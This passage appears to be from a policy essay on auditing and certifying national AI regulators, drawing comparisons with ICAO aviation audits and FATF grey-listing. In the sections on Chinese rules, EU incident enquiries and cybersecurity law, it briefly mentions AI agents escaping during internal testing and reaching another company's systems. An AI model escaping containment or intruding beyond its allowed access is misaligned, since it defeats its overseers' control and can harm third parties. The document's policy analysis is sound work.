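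The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007, after a series of accidents. Two years later it lifted the ban on Garuda, the national carrier, and three other airlines, but most stayed on the list, the last of them until June 2018. These gradual exemptions partly answer the objection that banning a whole country's airlines punishes its best companies. But the EU could make exceptions only because it had information about individual airlines. Inspectors can examine foreign aircraft when they land at European airports, whereas an AI model may run on servers that the importing country's inspectors cannot access.

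### Do higher scores mean fewer crashes?

*Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012) quotes ICAO's first annual report on global aviation safety as stating that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", a claim ICAO has made for years. The paper does not report how strong the correlation was or which countries were compared.

The regional figures only loosely fit ICAO's claim that states with higher audit scores have lower accident rates. Africa fits the pattern, since its airlines had 16.8 accidents per million departures in 2010, against a world average of 4.0, and in 2014 the regulators in ICAO's two regions for sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest scores for surveillance and for resolving safety issues. But Asia had the lowest accident rate of any region in 2010, at 3.1, compared with 5.4 in Latin America and the Caribbean, yet in 2014 South America's regulators scored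 higher than those of Asia and the Pacific on all eight elements. The years differ and the regions don't match exactly, so this doesn't refute ICAO's claim, but it suggests that much of the correlation may come from the gap between Africa and everywhere else.

That gap has other possible explanations. Poor countries have less money for inspectors, but also for radar, runways and pilot training, and their airlines tend to fly older aircraft. Any of these could raise the accident rate and would usually accompany a low audit score. The accident counts are also small. Africa had 17 accidents in 2010 on about 3% of the world's flights, so one accident more or less would have changed its rate by about one per million flights. Causation may also run the other way, because a bad accident record can prompt a government to reform its regulator and raise its score.

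For the 25th anniversary of its audit programme, ICAO took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 and calculated how many there would have been since then if that rate had stayed the same while traffic grew. The actual number was far lower and kept falling. Using the best earlier year makes the comparison stricter than using an average would. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the audits from that of other improvements after 1999, such as better cockpit warning systems and more reliable aircraft. ICAO also started the programme in response to a rise in accidents, and some improvement usually follows a bad run anyway. ICAO itself calls the audits one of several contributions.

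A more convincing study would follow the same countries over many years and test whether accidents fell after a score rose, compared with countries of similar income and with similar fleets whose scores had not changed. Even that would be hard because fatal accidents are now so rare. There were four worldwide in 2025, on 38 million flights, and one of them caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths. In any given year most countries have no fatal accident, however good or bad their regulator is. The present evidence makes it reasonable to believe that very weak oversight is dangerous, but it does not show how much safer a country becomes when its score rises from, say, 70% to 85%.

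### The 737 MAX and the limits of a good score

The United States has long scored well above the world average, and most other countries used to accept a new aircraft's approval by its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as sufficient. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

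The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees it had authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful during development, and FAA staff approved the aircraft without fully knowing what MCAS could do. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

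The seventh critical element of ICAO's framework covers this kind of delegation by requiring a state to supervise the people who carry out oversight for it. But an auditor checking this will mainly look for a documented procedure, trained staff and inspection records, all of which the FAA had. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to know which software function in which aircraft to examine, and then repeat its safety analysis. No team could do that for every approval during a visit of a few weeks. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a regulator's hardest technical decisions are right, though it is good evidence that the regulator is organised and active.

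Few states would have caught the mistake themselves. ICAO's audit questions about aircraft design apply only to countries that design aircraft, so most regulators can score well without being able to assess a new airliner. They rely on the regulator in the manufacturer's country, so its errors affect them too. A certification system for AI regulators would probably have the same weakness, because a few countries would host the most advanced developers and the rest would depend on those countries' evaluations.

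China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and dozens of other countries followed before the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, but European regulators waited until they had finished their own review in January 2021. During this period, no major market downgraded the United States or barred American airlines on the grounds that their regulator was defective. Governments banned the aircraft instead, because that was quick, dealt with the danger and cost them far less than cutting off American aviation. A state would either have the IAIO's certificate or lack it, so the certificate could not be used to restrict a single product, and members would have to ban a dangerous American model on their own initiative.

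## How FATF evaluates and lists countries

FATF also grades whole countries, but it puts more weight on results than ICAO does. Its assessors check whether a country has the right laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and separately judge whether those laws work. Governments spend years trying to get off its "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, although the list carries no sanctions. Iraq joined the list in June 2026 and Côte d'Ivoire left it that October.

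### From evaluation to listing

More than 200 jurisdictions take part in FATF's system. FATF evaluates its own members, and similar regional bodies evaluate the rest, including Iraq. Experts from other governments carry out these mutual evaluations, supported by a permanent secretariat. FATF (2022) planned the current round, which began in 2024, as a six-year cycle, so countries should get a full evaluation about twice as often as from ICAO.

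An evaluation starts at least 18 months before members discuss the report, under procedures updated in October 2024 (FATF, 2024). Assessors first compare the country's laws with FATF's standards, a set of 40 Recommendations that require a country, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to make banks identify their customers. They rate the country "compliant", "largely compliant", "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on each one. They do much of this at their desks. The country sends in its laws at least seven months before the assessors visit, and it receives a first draft of the legal analysis about two months later.

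The visit matters more for the other half of the assessment, which covers 11 "Immediate Outcomes". These are results that a working system should produce, such as successful prosecutions of money launderers and the confiscation of criminal profits. Each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. FinIntegrity explains that "moderate" means a country achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements. "Low" means that it needs fundamental improvements.

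The draft then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all the members. The plenary usually discusses it for three to four hours and can change the text only by consensus, so a government that dislikes a rating has to persuade everybody else. After the plenary adopts a report, participants have two weeks to point out serious errors. FATF publishes the report unless at least two participants raise the same serious error.

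FATF then refers the country to its International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that manages the lists, if the evaluation produced any of these results:

- "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations;
- either of those ratings on three or more of six key Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
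- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes.

ICAO's percentage counts every question equally, a weakness that FATF partly avoids by giving six key Recommendations more weight. A country can have good marks on 37 Recommendations and still face review because it failed three of the key ones. The thresholds for results are more lenient. A country rated moderate on all 11 outcomes needs major improvements on every one, but its results alone would not trigger a referral because none of its ratings is low.

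Any delegation can also nominate a country for review if it has direct knowledge of serious risks there. FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 after a request from the United States, and Pakistan stayed on the list until October 2022. A country also faces review if it refuses to take part in the system or to let its report be published promptly. The IAIO would treat refusal in much the same way.

### Which countries FATF puts first

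Meeting the referral criteria does not automatically put a country on the grey list. Since October 2024, FATF has given priority to a referred country only if it is a FATF member, a high-income country by the World Bank's definition with more than two banks, or a country whose financial sector exceeds $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). The other referred countries wait in a pool while their regional bodies follow their progress, but FATF can still take up any of them if it sees a particular risk.

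Countries that the UN classes as least developed get further protection. FATF (2024) announced that it would not prioritise them unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk, and that those under review could have two years instead of one to make progress. It expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the new round.

The procedures from the same month are less generous to poor countries than the announcement. A least developed country with more than $10 billion in broad money goes into the pool unless the review group agrees by consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. One dissenting member could therefore keep the country in active review, whereas under the announcement one dissenting member could keep it out. FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026.

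A country under active review gets an observation period, normally 12 months, to work through the main recommendations in its evaluation. If the experts following its progress do not then agree that it has at least largely done so, they draw up an action plan with deadlines. FATF asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to this plan and adds the country to the grey list. The grey list is therefore formally a list of countries that have promised to reform, and FATF issues a harsher public statement about countries that refuse to commit.

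Iraq's evaluation was complete in November 2024, and FATF listed the country 19 months later. According to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*, FATF acknowledged some progress in between, including better market-entry controls and new measures on real estate. But it wanted more investigations and prosecutions, better detection of informal money-transfer services, a legal framework for virtual-asset companies, and effective penalties for firms that break the rules. Such a delay is tolerable for money laundering because the weaknesses of a banking system change slowly, but an AI regulator would be listed for its oversight of models that developers had long since replaced.

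### Getting off the list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024. A listed country normally reports at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it falls behind, and FATF counts only laws that are already in force. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country strengthened its supervision of banks, gave the authorities better access to information on who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan. That allowed a site visit, and the plenary removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

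The visiting team has at least five members, who should already know the country's plan well. They meet officials, private companies and a minister to check that the reforms exist and that the government intends to keep them. The visit normally lasts two days. In that time the team can confirm that a new unit has staff and is opening cases, but can hardly find out whether it handles them well, so the decision depends mostly on what the country has reported over the previous two years.

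When a country falls behind, FATF can increase the pressure in stages. It can ask members to have their banks apply stricter checks and, if that fails, call for "countermeasures", which can include limits on financial dealings with the country. But FATF needs consensus for every public statement, so in principle any member can block one to protect a friendly country. The IAIO, with its single certificate, could not increase pressure in stages.

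In June, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) records no additions. That leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. FATF has told Vietnam that it will consider further steps unless it sees tangible improvements by February 2027.

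A separate list, usually called the black list, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but so far only for stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

### Why banks respond

Banks react when FATF grey-lists a country, even though FATF does not ask them to apply stricter checks to customers from there and discourages them from dropping whole classes of customers. American law does not require extra checks on the basis of a grey-listing alone either. Banks react largely because of duties they already have. For instance, an American bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering, and the grey list is authoritative, easily available evidence of this. A compliance officer who disregards the list will have to justify that decision if the account later turns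 out to have moved drug money, but is unlikely to be punished for turning a customer away.

A bank's simplest response to a listing is to ask for more documents, which makes payments slower and more expensive. Some banks go further and close accounts, a practice called de-risking. Small accounts become unprofitable first, because a thorough check costs about as much for them as for large ones. Investors may also use the list as a shortcut. A fund manager who knows little about Papua New Guinea's banks can see that FATF has doubts about them and invest elsewhere.

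Some governments have also written consequences into law. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and EU banks must apply enhanced checks to business with them. Crowell & Moring's *EU Amendments To List Of High-Risk AML/CTF Countries* (2026) reports that in January the EU added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands, both on FATF's grey list, and removed six African countries. The EU also added Russia, which is on neither of FATF's lists. The United Kingdom's own list follows FATF's. These laws resemble the "strong" version of the IAIO, in which members would commit in advance to act on a bad result, although the EU decides for itself which countries to include.

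An AI certifier could not count on companies to respond to a listing as banks do. Banks already have legal duties to know their customers, and departments to carry them out, when FATF adds a country to its grey list. A company that buys access to a foreign AI model generally has no comparable duty to check how well the model's home country regulates AI, and little reason to check if the model is cheap and works well. Governments would have to create that duty before listing a country could do it much harm.

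### How much does a listing cost?

The largest estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which finds that capital inflows fall on average by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF lists a country. If that fall lasted a single quarter, it would amount to about 1.9% of a year's GDP. A study for the Inter-American Development Bank finds that bank and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, so the IMF figure is about three to six times as large.

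Kida and Paetzold also review research by Kudrle; Farias and de Almeida; Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro; Collin, Cook and Soramaki; and the political scientist Julia Morse. The results vary widely.

| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Cross-border bank flows in 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | Foreign direct investment in 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–2006 | Lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
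| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Bank flows in 126 countries, 2000–2015 | Outflows up about 23% a year; no significant change in inflows |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Number of payments over the SWIFT bank network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse (2019) | Growth in banks' cross-border liabilities in 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows lower by 15–16% |
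| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | All capital inflows in emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Bank and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of these results look further apart than they are because the studies measure different things. Collin and colleagues count payments, so a bank that stops handling thousands of small remittances could cause a 10% fall in the number of payments without much change in their total value. Morse's figure is a percentage of bank inflows, which may be small compared with GDP. The studies also cover different countries. Kudrle looks only at tax havens, whose customers may care less than others about a reputation for lax controls.

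Kida and Paetzold's method is the most elaborate. Their model is

inflows = *α* × listing + controls + country effect + error,

where "listing" equals 1 around the date of the announcement and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the effect they want to estimate. The difficulty is choosing the controls, since interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and much else also move capital. They build 2,842 candidate variables and reduce them with lasso, a form of regression that penalises complexity and drops variables that add little. They run it once to find the variables that predict inflows and again to find those that predict listing. An ordinary regression then includes everything that either run selected. Without the second run, they might leave out something that makes a listing more likely and also drives investors away, and blame the listing for its effects.

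This does not fully solve the problem, because FATF does not choose countries at random. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as chronic poverty, but not recent changes, such as the onset of a government's collapse. A collapsing government might neglect its financial regulators and frighten investors at the same time. Kida and Paetzold's domestic controls all date from a year earlier, which avoids treating a result of the listing as a cause of it, but a political crisis in the months just before a listing could then be counted as part of the listing's effect.

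Investors can react well before a country is listed, because its evaluation usually comes out more than a year earlier. Kida and Paetzold find that capital outflows rise a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because residents know more than foreigners about what is coming. Measuring only the quarter of the announcement would therefore miss money that had already left, but a longer window includes more unrelated events. Kida and Paetzold's estimate is 4.8% of GDP with a window of one quarter on either side of the announcement, 7.6% with three quarters, which they prefer, and 8.2% with four. The choice of window could explain a good part of the gap between their figure and the Inter-American Development Bank's.

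The study also includes few cases of grey-listing, which make up roughly 40 of its nearly 6,000 combinations of country and quarter, or about 0.7%. Its 95% confidence interval for the average decline runs from 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP, and the study concludes from this that most listed countries suffer a decline in that range. But the interval shows how uncertain the average is, and individual countries may vary much more.

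The size of the estimate is a reason for caution. Only about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in Kida and Paetzold's data had a larger quarterly fall in inflows during the global financial crisis. It would be surprising if a widely expected announcement that obliges few banks to act usually did that much damage. The lasting effect is probably smaller too, because inflows recover after the first shock, and outflows also fall in the quarter of the listing, which offsets about half of the drop. Kida and Paetzold find signs that some money moves into informal channels, but not enough to explain the decline.

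Together, the studies make it likely that grey-listing has an economic cost, at least for countries that depend on foreign banks. They don't establish how large that cost is, and an average of 7.6% of GDP is not a reliable forecast for the next country listed.

### New laws and old habits

Governments seem to respond to being listed. In her 2019 study, Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line with FATF's standard. She argues that banks and investors treat a listed country as a greater risk, and its government changes the law to win them back. This is encouraging for an AI certifier because it suggests that an organization with no power to punish anyone can get parliaments to legislate.

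It is hard to tell from this comparison how much of the reform comes from fear of losing business and how much from giving finance ministries specific instructions. Listed countries start with more laws missing, and FATF gives them a plan that names those laws and sets deadlines. They also get attention and advice that other countries don't.

A new law may change very little. This objection is more serious, and ICAO's scores also support it. Training prosecutors takes years and investigating well-connected bankers makes enemies, so a government that mainly wants its banks' foreign accounts back has good reason to pass the law and stop there.

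FATF answers this objection with its effectiveness ratings, which it introduced in the previous round of evaluations because good laws had proved to be weak evidence of good practice. The ratings have largely confirmed this. Trager and colleagues cite 76% compliance with the Recommendations for 2022, but only 43% of FATF's members and 14% of the countries in its regional bodies achieved a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the same round, according to AML Intelligence (2022). The objection is therefore right about many countries, but much of the evidence for it comes from FATF's own assessors.

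Because FATF rates results, it is also harder for a country to leave the list by passing laws alone. Iraq's plan includes increasing investigations and prosecutions, and Côte d'Ivoire had to increase its own. But counts like these measure activity, and they can rise even if criminals launder as much money as before. A police force can open more cases by choosing easy ones, and banks can file more reports of suspicious transactions by reporting almost everything.

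Iraq returned to FATF's monitoring eight years after leaving it. Its earlier reforms may have weakened, or FATF may have become more demanding, but one case is not enough to tell which. A better test would compare the effectiveness ratings of countries at their next evaluation after leaving the list with those of similar countries that FATF never listed. The current round of evaluations should make this comparison possible by about 2030.

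### Charities and poor countries

A listing also harms people other than the officials who neglected their work. Charities are especially exposed because many of them send modest sums to dangerous places, often through local partners that a foreign bank has never heard of. Such customers require a lot of checking and bring the bank very little profit. When FATF strengthened its warning on Myanmar in October 2026, it added that stricter controls should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate non-profit work or the money that migrants send home. But a bank can follow that advice only by examining each customer, and banks close accounts to avoid that expense.

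Governments can also cause harm by misusing FATF's requirements. FATF expects countries to stop terrorists from abusing charities, and Iraq's action plan includes tighter controls on risks in the non-profit sector. A government could use such a requirement to justify harassing its critics, and a foreign assessor might count the new controls as progress. Studies of capital flows would miss nearly all of this harm, because a clinic that loses its funding makes no visible difference to a country's inflows as a share of GDP.

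Poor countries tend to do badly in the evaluations. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). These countries have few financial investigators, and a listing adds to their work. AML Intelligence describes a cycle in which the officials meant to carry out the reforms spend their time writing progress reports about them.

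In February 2025, the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that more than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. By the end of October 2026, only four of the 18 listed countries were. The share fell mainly because countries such as Nigeria, South Africa and Namibia completed their plans and left the list. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, which are far poorer, are still on it. The priority rules of 2024 can explain little of the drop, because they apply to countries entering review in the new round.

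FATF's members also agreed in October to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, which would concentrate on the reforms likely to matter most, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). These assessments and the $10 billion threshold rest on the idea that a country with a small financial system can do little harm to others. That is plausible for banking, where the amount of money passing through a country roughly limits the damage, but it would be a riskier assumption for AI. A small, poor state could rent land and power to a foreign company for a very large data centre, so an AI certifier that wanted to make allowances for weak regulators would have to consider the computing power in a country rather than the size of its economy.

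## What an auditor would check in a national AI regulator

An auditor could reuse most of ICAO's eight critical elements, since an AI regulator also needs powers, staff and a way to make companies correct their faults. The checklist below combines ICAO's separate elements on laws and regulations, and adds incident investigation because some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In the checklist, "law" includes any written rule.

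| Function | What the auditor would ask | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can the regulator demand a developer's internal documents and access to its models, and punish a refusal? | Law |
| Independent authority | Can a minister stop an investigation? Has the regulator ever acted against a developer that its government wanted to protect? | Law; result |
| Qualified staff | How many employees can test a frontier model themselves, and how many tests did they complete last year? | Result |
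| Technical guidance | Has the regulator told developers how to measure dangerous capabilities? Do its own case files follow that guidance? | Law; result |
| Release decisions | Must a developer get approval before releasing a high-risk model? Which releases has the regulator delayed or restricted? | Law; result |
| Continuing surveillance | Which checks did the regulator begin last year without waiting for a complaint or an accident? | Result |
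| Incident investigation | Must developers report incidents that happen during testing? How soon after the last serious incident did the regulator question the developer? | Law; result |
| Enforcement | What did developers change after the last five violations, and how did the regulator confirm it? | Result |

A regulator can satisfy an auditor on paper more easily about its laws than about its results, but results are harder to interpret. A regulator that has never delayed a release may be timid, or it may supervise careful developers. To find out which, the auditor would have to read the file on the riskiest recent release and check whether anyone had seriously considered stopping it.

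### Legal powers

The European Union would pass the first question. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine these companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems. An auditor in Berlin would therefore find that the main powers over frontier models lie in Brussels, so the IAIO would probably have to certify the EU as a unit.

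The US federal government would fail the same question. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is also voluntary.

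The government seems to have more power in practice than these texts suggest, since it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models in the same month as the executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. An auditor would have to decide whether such pressure counts as a legal power, given that a developer cannot know in advance when the government will use it.

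Several American states have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a rule on use, a 2025 ban on AI therapy that its professional-licensing department enforces. Counting such laws towards an American certificate would be awkward because the White House has issued orders to halt state regulation of AI, so the federal government would be trying to remove the rules that had earned the certificate.

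Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' agreement, so an auditor would fail it on legal powers. It would do much better on practical work, because by December 2025 it had published evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

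China would pass the check on law, at least for services that companies offer to the public. It has binding rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content and systems that imitate human conversation. Providers of public-facing services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. But the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during internal testing.

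### Staff and independence

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. An auditor could learn little from these numbers without also knowing how many of the staff can run a difficult test and how many tests they have finished.

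An international auditor would have to recruit from much the same small group of experts as the regulators it audited. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the EU's Scientific Panel and also co-led the World Internet Conference's study, which graded France, Germany and Italy, among others. This overlap is not a sign of bias.

Formal independence is a stricter test than those in ICAO's elements, and none of these national regimes would clearly pass it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also has to deal with American trade threats. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The British institute belongs to a ministry that also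 promotes the AI industry, and China's main internet regulator is also a Communist Party office. A test that almost every regulator fails does little to separate good regulators from bad ones, so the auditor would learn more from a case in which the regulator had acted against its government's commercial interests.

### From release to enforcement

Of these regimes, only China's requires developers to go through an official procedure before releasing a general-purpose service, and part of that procedure checks for political content. An auditor concerned with cyberattacks or biological weapons might find that a regulator could block a release but used that power mainly for other purposes.

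Oversight in the United States could be better in practice than in law. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. A voluntary process may achieve as much as a compulsory one for as long as every leading developer submits its models and waits for an answer.

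An outsider cannot easily check whether they do. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the benchmark that determines which models it covers is classified. In mid-October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries would have to rely on American tests that no international auditor had seen.

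Surveillance depends heavily on what companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria and noted that new laws increasingly include such documents in their reporting requirements. A regulator could assess a framework's content in a similar way and reject an empty one, or it could merely confirm that the company had posted one. Even a good framework is little evidence of how a company behaves. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. The auditor should therefore ask for a case in which the regulator compared a company's practices with its framework.

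The AI Office has begun this kind of work. It sent its first formal information requests in late August (the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests to those companies are decent evidence of surveillance, because the AI Office must have looked for missing documents without waiting for an accident.

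The record on incidents is less clear. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face's systems four months earlier. The August requests may already have raised the matter, but an auditor would need to read them to know. The newsletter also summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results. The EU has shown that it can request information from companies, but so far there is much less evidence that it can verify what they send.

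It is too early to judge European enforcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year time limit, with a maximum of ten years. This would keep a slow investigation from expiring, but a developer could replace the model in question many times before the investigation ended.

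### Grading countries from public documents

The closest existing exercise to an audit is the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries on 22 indicators. The organization is based in Beijing, and Chinese researchers did most of the writing. For each country they answered 130 yes-or-no questions using public searches of laws, official announcements, membership lists and company documents, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D. No country receives an overall score or rank.

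The study treats grades of S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". Countries did best on institutions and organization, where 51% of the grades were S or A. They did worst, at 27%, on accountability and ecosystem governance, which includes responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached S or A for setting standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controls on deployment.

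This resembles ICAO's finding that states write rules more readily than they enforce them, but the grading criteria partly cause the pattern. A country cannot get an A for incident reporting unless its authorities have published records of dealing with a specific AI incident since 2024. To get an A for deployment controls, they must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system. A well-prepared country where nothing has gone wrong can therefore get at most a B.

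Other criteria are lenient. For independent verification, a voluntary government testing scheme can earn a country an A if it has published findings on a specific system. For adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, published results from domestic institutions are enough. The sources for this indicator include companies' own safety reports, so a country can apparently earn an A because its developers test their own models. That grade makes sense in a study of a whole country's readiness, but an IAIO auditor could not use it to judge the regulator.

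The study also credits France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations, and it counts state and provincial laws. The AI Office's work could thus improve three countries' grades, and a Californian law could improve the American grade. The study does not count general cybersecurity rules unless they mention AI, although a duty to report hacking might well apply to an intrusion by an AI agent.

Public searches also favor countries that publish more. The World Internet Conference warns that a country may have an arrangement even if a search finds no evidence of it, as with the unpublished American framework. Outsiders who grade companies face a similar problem. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers had to grade them mostly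 on what was already public.

To issue certificates, the IAIO would have to turn 22 grades into one decision. It could require a minimum grade on a few indicators, as FATF does with its six key Recommendations. But if it required at least an A for deployment controls, 19 of the 24 countries would fail.

### Auditing without settled standards

ICAO's auditors can compare a country's rules on pilot licensing with an annex that governments have agreed on. AI has many written standards but no equivalent of the annexes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, many overlapping or competing. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the closest to being widely adopted. The standard covers how an organization should manage its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. It doesn't set a level of capability at which a model becomes too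 dangerous to release, so a company could meet the standard and still release such a model.

The EU is writing its own standards, and a system that meets them will count as complying with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. This work has been slow, which is one reason the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* also reports declining cooperation between the European standards bodies and their international counterparts, so the European standards may differ from those other countries use.

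Even the legal status of China's standards is unclear from outside the country. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes them as mandatory, whereas the Future of Life Institute calls the national standards on AI risk management voluntary. China issues both kinds, so both descriptions can be right about different documents, and an auditor would have to check each standard separately.

In February 2026 an international network of national evaluation institutes made some progress on testing methods by publishing areas of consensus on automated evaluations. But the World Internet Conference notes that evaluations of the same model can produce different conclusions if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and adversarial tests. A regulator could therefore follow a respectable method and still disagree with another country's regulator about whether a model was safe to release.

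Supporters of certification can reply that audits should begin with institutional capacity. An auditor can check whether a regulator can demand documents, employs people who understand them, and questions developers promptly after an accident, even without an agreed danger threshold. A regulator that can hire good engineers and stand up to a large company will also probably cope with new models better than one that has copied the current best standard into law.

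This reply is convincing for most of the checklist, but it doesn't settle what the regulator should be enforcing. If auditors judged each regulator only against its own country's law, a country could pass most easily by having an undemanding law. A regulator overseeing a voluntary process would score very well, because developers can hardly violate it. The IAIO would therefore need to require a legal minimum, such as the powers to obtain documents, receive incident reports and stop a release. States could agree on those powers without agreeing on how to measure a model's ability to design a pathogen.

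For individual release decisions, the auditor could check whether officials had looked at the test results, answered obvious objections and recorded their reasons. Courts often review administrative decisions this way, without deciding whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Such an audit would expose a regulator that approved everything without reading it, but it would also pass one that had carefully applied a threshold set far too high. It would therefore be useful for helping regulators improve but a weak basis for closing a market.

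## Auditing the quality of national evaluations of frontier models

A regulator can record careful reasons for allowing a release and still be wrong if it relied on unreliable test results. Many of the test results that regulators use come from national evaluation institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), so an auditor would have to judge their work too. This is easier in one respect than judging the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, because anyone with access to the same model can rerun the test.

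### What happens before a release

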